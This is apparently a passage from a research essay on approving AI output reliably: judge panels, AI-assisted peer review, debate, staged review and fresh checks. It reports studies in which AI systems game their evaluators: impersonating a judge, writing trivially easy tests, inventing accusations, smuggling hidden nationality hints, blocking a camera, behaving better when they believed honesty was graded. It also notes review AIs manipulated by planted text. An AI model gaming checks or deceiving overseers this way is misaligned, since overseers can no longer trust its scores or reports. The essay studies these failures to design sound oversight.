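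Asking one model repeatedly helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from the model Qwen3, so even an unlimited number of votes is equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. Mixing models helps more, although greater independence doesn't always make a panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weaker ones, producing a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. On a set of safety questions, it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three models.

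Panels of reward models also reduce the problem without solving it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining five reward models improved the final quality of best-of-N by up to about 30%, and by up to 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that some forms of reward hacking survived because all the reward models made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that as the panel grows, the AI converges on the behaviour that best suits the panel's average, which includes any bias the members share.

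In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, five judges together chose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. They picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and they overrated the answer they picked by less. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average. The AI that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so differences would have been hard to detect.

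Training applies much more selection pressure than choosing among 32 answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI on mathematics problems, using the average of eight votes from one weaker AI judge as the reward. The AI learned to add text impersonating the judge to its answers. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

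### AI assistance for human reviewers

An AI can also help people judge instead of replacing them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the machine-learning conference ICML. Some reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, while others could not use it at all. Papers under the two policies had almost identical average scores (3.32 and 3.31 out of 6) and acceptance rates (26.5% and 27.0%). Reviews were about 7% longer where the conference allowed AI, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, partly because of their length.

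The trial does not show whether AI critiques help, because both policies prohibited reviewers from asking an AI to assess a paper. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers barred from using AI said they had used it anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed some uses reported a prohibited one. Average scores could also be equal even if the policies changed which papers scored well.

The organisers of another conference, AAAI, provided complete AI reviews. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey again measures approval, and does not establish that the AI reviews were more accurate.

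Giving every reviewer the same critique can turn independent errors into shared ones. In a small test from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A single case with different reviewers proves little, but the risk is easy to calculate. Suppose a critique reduces the noise in each review from 2.45 to 1.5 times the variance of quality, and half of the remaining noise comes from the critique.

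| | Without the critique | With the same critique for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from quality, one review | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Share of variance from quality, average of three | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Share of variance from quality, average of eight | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between two panels of three | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Giving every reviewer the same critique can improve each review but make the panel's combined judgment worse, because the reviewers then share the critique's errors. An organiser who measured reliability by repeating the review with a second panel and the same critique would still see a large improvement, because both panels would share those errors. Reviewers stay more independent if they give a score before seeing the critique, or if they receive critiques from different sources.

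Debate gives the reviewer two opposing arguments instead of one. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for both a true and a false statement about a scientific topic. People who read the debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These changes may overstate the advantage of debate, because a group that starts below 50% would rise towards 50% just by guessing again. The final difference of nine points could also be due to chance, since each group had only roughly 80 to 90 people.

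*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judging claims about COVID-19 were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, the single adviser raised confidence about twice as much as debate did. This adviser, too, argued for the wrong answer half the time, so neither experiment shows how debate compares with an assistant that is usually right.

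### Whether the assistant misses the same flaws

An assistant helps most when it catches flaws that the reviewer misses. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of serious flaws and an assistant misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 8% of serious flaws escape both. If the reviewer misses everything the assistant misses, 20% escape both.

When an AI wrote the candidate, the assistant may also miss the same flaws that the writer missed. Suppose a model writes a plan, corrects every flaw it can recognise, and later reviews the plan. It may catch none of the remaining flaws, even if it catches 80% of the flaws in other people's plans. Using a different model may not solve this, since the strongest models from different companies share many errors. An assistant may also be biased towards candidates written by related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that AI judges favoured answers from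 their own model family in all four families tested.

A candidate can also target a reviewer's AI assistant. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI review systems, including the one it introduces, often failed when a paper contained text designed to manipulate them. If a human reviewer relies on such a system, the manipulation can also affect the human's decision.

An assistant that comes from the same model as the candidate can still help if it is rewarded for finding fault. In a second version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, and accuracy with the critic did not collapse as training continued. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%.

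However, the critic was rewarded for winning whether or not it was right. In early experiments without a word limit, it won nearly every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Even with a word limit, it learned to attack correct solutions, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm them. The result is encouraging for mathematics but weaker evidence for tasks where a judge finds it harder to tell real flaws from invented ones.

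An organiser can measure how independent an assistant is by collecting outputs with known flaws, including flaws that the candidate model missed in its own work. Reviewers then judge some of these outputs alone and others with the assistant. They also judge some sound outputs, to show how often the assistant leads them to reject good work. In the example above, a combined miss rate near 8% would suggest the assistant's misses are largely independent of the reviewer's, while a rate near 20% would suggest they overlap. A rate above 20% would mean the reviewer sometimes ignores correct warnings.

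## Reviewing in stages and checking the winner afresh

Giving every candidate a large panel wastes most of the work, because most candidates have no chance of winning. A conference that accepts a quarter of its papers spends about three-quarters of its reviewing hours on papers it rejects. An organiser can instead review every candidate briefly and save most of the reviewing for the few that might win. The later reviews help most if they come from people who did not pick the finalists and rely on evidence the first stage did not use. An error that got a candidate through the first stage is then unlikely to help it again.

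### A staged funnel for conference papers

Arbuzov and colleagues, whose simulated submission limits did little for selection, also simulated a conference that reviews in stages:

- An AI checks each full paper for clear writing and basic errors of reasoning, and turns back the worst fifth.
- An AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper in a fixed format, and the authors correct it. Each submission also supplies one author as a reader. A reader puts ten random summaries in order, and twenty readers rank each paper this way.
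- The top 30% of submissions get three full reviews each. The reviewers check whether the paper delivers what its summary claims.

| Stage, per 1,000 submissions | Papers in | Papers kept | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI check | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Ranking of summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Full reviews | 300 | 245 | 1,800 |

The total is 3,400 hours, compared with 6,000 for three full reviews of every paper. In the simulation, the staged conference also chooses better.

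| Paper's true rank | Accepted today | Accepted by the staged funnel |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 3–10% | 74% | 95.5% |
| 10–25% | 51% | 68.5% |
| 25–50% | 26% | 18% |
| Bottom half | 5% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the twenty rankings. If each is as accurate as a full review, their average has a reliability of almost 0.9, compared with 0.55 for three reviews. But nobody has measured how accurate the rankings would be. Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that every judgment in the funnel, including the AI's, is as noisy as one full review today, with a noise variance 2.45 times the variance of quality. This implies that someone who spends six minutes on a summary judges the paper as well as someone who spends two hours on all of it.

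The funnel still does better even if that assumption is far off. With summary rankings three times as noisy, it accepts 85.8% of papers in the top 3–10%. That share falls to today's 74% only if the rankings and the full reviews are both six times as noisy. There is also some evidence from practice. Applicants for time on the ALMA telescope rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, they disagreed about as much as panel reviewers had before discussion.

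Shared taste is a more serious problem, because the simulation counts anything that all readers agree on as quality. If twenty readers all preferred work that is easy to summarise, they would agree closely, and the simulation would count this as success. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the funnel might favour such work.

The full reviews barely affect the simulated ranking. The final order gives the summary rankings 87% of the weight, and one full review per finalist would do as well as three. The reviews are meant to catch papers whose evidence does not support their claims, but the simulation contains no such papers, so it cannot show how much catching them helps.

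Anyone who adopts an automated first stage also needs to know what it wrongly rejects. Arbuzov and colleagues propose sending a random 5% of the rejected papers on to the next stage, which is about 300 papers at the size of NeurIPS 2026. If the AI check were removing one in twenty of the papers that deserve acceptance, about 19 of the 300 should rank above the acceptance line, rising to about 38 if it were removing one in ten.

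Summaries of AI output need more protection, because an AI trained on the results of the ranking stage would learn to write summaries that rank well. A person or a different model whose training does not depend on the ranking should write them instead.

### Scoring the winner again

Arbuzov and colleagues also searched hundreds of possible funnels. Because of the winner's curse, they rescored the ones they picked on new simulation runs, a check that works for any winner.

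Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals and a panel with a reliability of 0.55 and no shared error. Scores average 5, with a standard deviation of one point. The top proposal scores 7.5 on average, but its true quality averages 6.4. A second panel with the same reliability then scores that proposal without seeing the first score. Because this panel did not help choose the proposal, its score also averages 6.4.

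The second score is right on average but can be well off in a single case, with a typical error of 0.67 points. Shrinking the first score towards the mean reduces this to 0.50, but only if the laboratory knows the panel's reliability and the normal model holds. Using both scores reduces the typical error to 0.40. The second score, however, is unbiased even if the laboratory has misjudged its first panel.

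The bias returns if candidates compete on the second score. The table compares three ways of using the same two panels.

| How the laboratory chooses | Average second score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first score | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Ten finalists, highest second score | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Ten finalists, highest average of both scores | 7.2 | 6.6 |

Sending ten finalists to the second panel yields a slightly better proposal, but the second score now overstates its quality by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Using both scores gives the best choice, but an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality then requires a third panel. The staged funnel combines its summary rankings with its full reviews for the same reason. If it ranked the finalists by the full reviews alone, a paper in the top 0.5% would become a spotlight or oral 67% of the time instead of 97%.

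Competition can also build up over time. Suppose the laboratory repeats the procedure 20 times, sends only one winner per round to the second panel, and then funds the proposal with the highest second score. On average, that score is 8.0 and the proposal's true quality is 7.0. A developer does the same thing by training 20 versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on a "held-out" evaluation.

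Training on the second panel's scores is worse, because the panel then becomes the approver and the AI learns its repeated errors. It is therefore safest to use a fresh score to measure a choice that someone has already made. Hu and Tang's separate test items were more useful for measuring the final gain than for deciding which changes to keep.

### When a fresh check fails

A fresh check cannot remove an error that both evaluations make, even if the second one uses entirely new data.

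Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove this with an example that we can restate in terms of a drug. The drug's benefit rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 points at 99% of the maximum dose, and then falls to zero at the maximum dose. Researchers give random doses to a huge number of patients and fit a straight line to the results. The line has a typical error of only about 6 points. It predicts a benefit of 99.5 points at the maximum dose, so the researchers choose that dose, which has no benefit.

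They might now try to check the choice by sample splitting, which means choosing with one part of the data and evaluating with another. They fit a second line to new patients, and it matches the first, again predicting 99.5 points. Very few patients in either group received a dose near the maximum, so the error there hardly affects the line's overall accuracy. But choosing the highest prediction means choosing the full dose, where the line is wrong. A real check would be to give the full dose to new patients and record what happens.

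A more flexible model may not solve the problem, because with limited data it still has to favour simple patterns. Suppose nearly all the refugees in a dataset went to city B, and those who spoke better English found work more often. The data cannot show whether English helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a common method, attributes part of the effect to each explanation, and does so again on new data. If English helps equally in both cities, the method will wrongly predict that people with weak English would do better in city A than in B.

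Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real use of such predictions, the assignment of refugees to 43 places in the United States. They built the data so that no assignment could raise overall employment, but an earlier study's method still produced an estimated gain of around 60%. Retraining the evaluating model on resampled data removed most of the false gain for one type of model, reduced it for another, and did not reduce it for a third type. In a sample of 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from optimised decisions, 53 relied on a model's predictions in this way.

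The simulation shows that the method would report a large gain whether or not the real assignments worked, which does not mean that they failed. An estimate based only on refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them was unbiased, but it was very noisy because, with 43 places, there were few such people. An evaluator may therefore have to accept either bias or a lot of noise.

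An AI developer faces the same problem when checking a model's outputs with a second reward model. The second reward model is trained on new comparisons, but if neither dataset contains the unusual answers that optimisation produces, both reward models may overrate them.

Human reviewers can also share a blind spot. In the earlier example, 0.15 of the panel's reliability of 0.55 came from shared error. The best of 100 proposals then scores 7.5 with the first panel and 6.4 with the second, as before, but its true quality is 6.0. The second panel removes about three-quarters of the overstatement, and the rest can't be detected from the two scores. If an output fools everyone on both panels, the second review removes none of the overstatement.

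### Work samples and trial periods

Employers have long used checks that rely on a different kind of evidence. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a faulty program. A trial period lets the employer watch someone do the whole job before making the appointment permanent.

A check can be useful even if it is less accurate than the first evaluation, and it helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first evaluation. Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews correlate with job performance at 0.42 and work samples at 0.33. If the two ratings correlate with each other at 0.3, an employer who combines them in the best proportions reaches a correlation of 0.47 with job performance. If they correlate at 0.7, the work sample adds almost nothing.

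Work samples are also harder to fake than claims about oneself, as long as the employer knows who did the work. An applicant who takes the task home can give it to an AI. Trial periods give the most direct evidence, but an employer can try out only a few people, and those people may work harder while someone is watching. The manager who chose someone may also be reluctant to admit a mistake, so another person should judge how the trial went.

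For AI output, the equivalents are running a program on hidden tests, carrying out a sample of research proposals, and releasing a model to a small group first. As with a trial period, a model's good behaviour in a small release may not last if the trial is obvious. A later version of o3 kept its promises more often when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI reviewers should likewise produce evidence people can check, instead of predicting the score a human would give. It models authors who divide their effort between real quality and appearance. Suppose a little real work raises a paper's score by one point, and the same effort spent on appearance raises it by two points if nobody verifies the claims. If reviewers verify fewer than half of all papers, effort spent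 on appearance raises scores more on average, and authors stop working on quality.

Few organisations could verify half of what an AI can produce. Reviewing in stages makes the task manageable because they need to verify only the finalists. Polish can still help a bad candidate become a finalist and push out a better one, but it cannot make the bad candidate win if every winner must pass that check.

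### Approval before the results are known

Another way to keep luck out of a decision is to decide before the results exist. For a registered report, researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow it. The journal therefore cannot select for random error in the result. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

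*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers were not randomly assigned to a format, and some may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, so the journal's decision may not explain the whole difference. Support was less common in sports science, where a survey, *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found it in 55.5% of the 1,206 articles that stated a hypothesis.

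Research on psychic powers offers a more revealing comparison, because if such powers do not exist, only about 5% of tests should be significant. *Registered reports*, a study of a parapsychology journal, found that 8.4% of tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in other papers. The 95% confidence interval for the registered reports runs from 4.0% to 16.8%, so chance could explain their results. The rate in the other papers is too high to be chance, which suggests that selection or flexible analysis produced many of their findings.

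Preregistering a study, which means recording its plan in advance, is not enough if the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the result. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered psychology studies with similar studies that were not. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower and their effects were no smaller.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. These ratings are themselves a form of approval, but they give no sign that approving plans leads to dull research, as editors might fear.

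Prior approval would be even more useful for research by AI agents, which can try many analyses with little effort. If an effect does not exist, the chance of at least one significant result rises from 23% with five independent analyses to 99% with 100. When an approver sets the analysis before the agent sees the data, the agent cannot pick whichever analysis gives a significant result.

### Approving an AI's steps by foresight

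MONA, the Google DeepMind training method described at the start, applies a similar idea to AI by rewarding each step for how useful it looks in advance rather than for what follows.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an AI write tests for a program and then write the program. The AI earned a reward at the first step if the tests were correct, and at the second if the program passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the first step credit for success at the second, so the AI learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its programs passed those tests but did badly on hidden ones. MONA used the same rewards without passing credit back. With MONA, the AI's measured score was lower, but its programs did better on the hidden tests.

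The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In another experiment, an AI rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the score. When they based approval of each rewrite on the loan decision a fixed copy of the AI made from it, the AI learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites. The copy picked up the hints, although nobody had trained it to.

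The shopping assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome improved, but its claims could not affect that outcome. The loan model, however, could influence the decisions that determined its reward. Outcomes are safe to reward only if the AI cannot manipulate them or how people measure them. A developer who is unsure whether it can do so can still audit the approver against outcomes without rewarding the AI for them.

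MONA relies on the overseer's foresight, so the AI cannot learn a brilliant step that looks like a mistake to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. Besides sycophancy, the method does not prevent other one-step tricks, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to its tests.

Finding a good enough overseer is also difficult. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small simulated world in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. With ideal approval, the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With an approver trained from examples, the best agent never cheated but did the task only 11.9% of the time. That agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may just have needed more training. Because it rarely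 achieved anything, it also had little opportunity to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

### A checklist for approving AI output

The steps below are in order, because the later ones depend on measurements from the earlier ones.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what true quality means and how to measure it without the approver, at least for a sample. | The only available measure is another approval score. |
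| 2. Have two separate panels score a random sample of the AI's actual outputs. | The panels agree little more than chance would produce, or much less than they did on a more varied set. |
| 3. Reward people or AI systems for raising the approval score by any means, and measure quality before and after. | Scores rise more than quality, or altered outputs fill the top ranks. |
| 4. Choose the number of candidates by checking the quality of the top-scored outputs at that number. | The highest-ranked outputs are worse than those ranked just below them. |
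| 5. Fix the tests and the standard for success before the AI produces its results. | Someone changes the test after seeing which output would pass. |
| 6. Screen every candidate cheaply, and send a random sample of the rejects to the next stage. | Many of those rejects rank among the finalists. |
| 7. Give the finalists to new reviewers with the source material and enough time. Include some outputs with known flaws, and record scores before any discussion. | Reviewers approve the flawed outputs, or change their scores to match the others without giving a reason. |
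| 8. Choose the winner using all the evidence, then have a fresh panel score it. | Over many decisions, the winners' scores fall much further than the measured reliability predicts, or do not fall at all, which suggests that the second panel knew the first scores or that the two share errors. |
| 9. Put some of the winners to use on a small scale and measure the results. | Fresh scores stay high but the results are poor. |
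| 10. Keep the fresh check out of training and out of the choice between versions, and replace it once it has influenced either. | Scores on the check rise from one version to the next while real results stay the same. |
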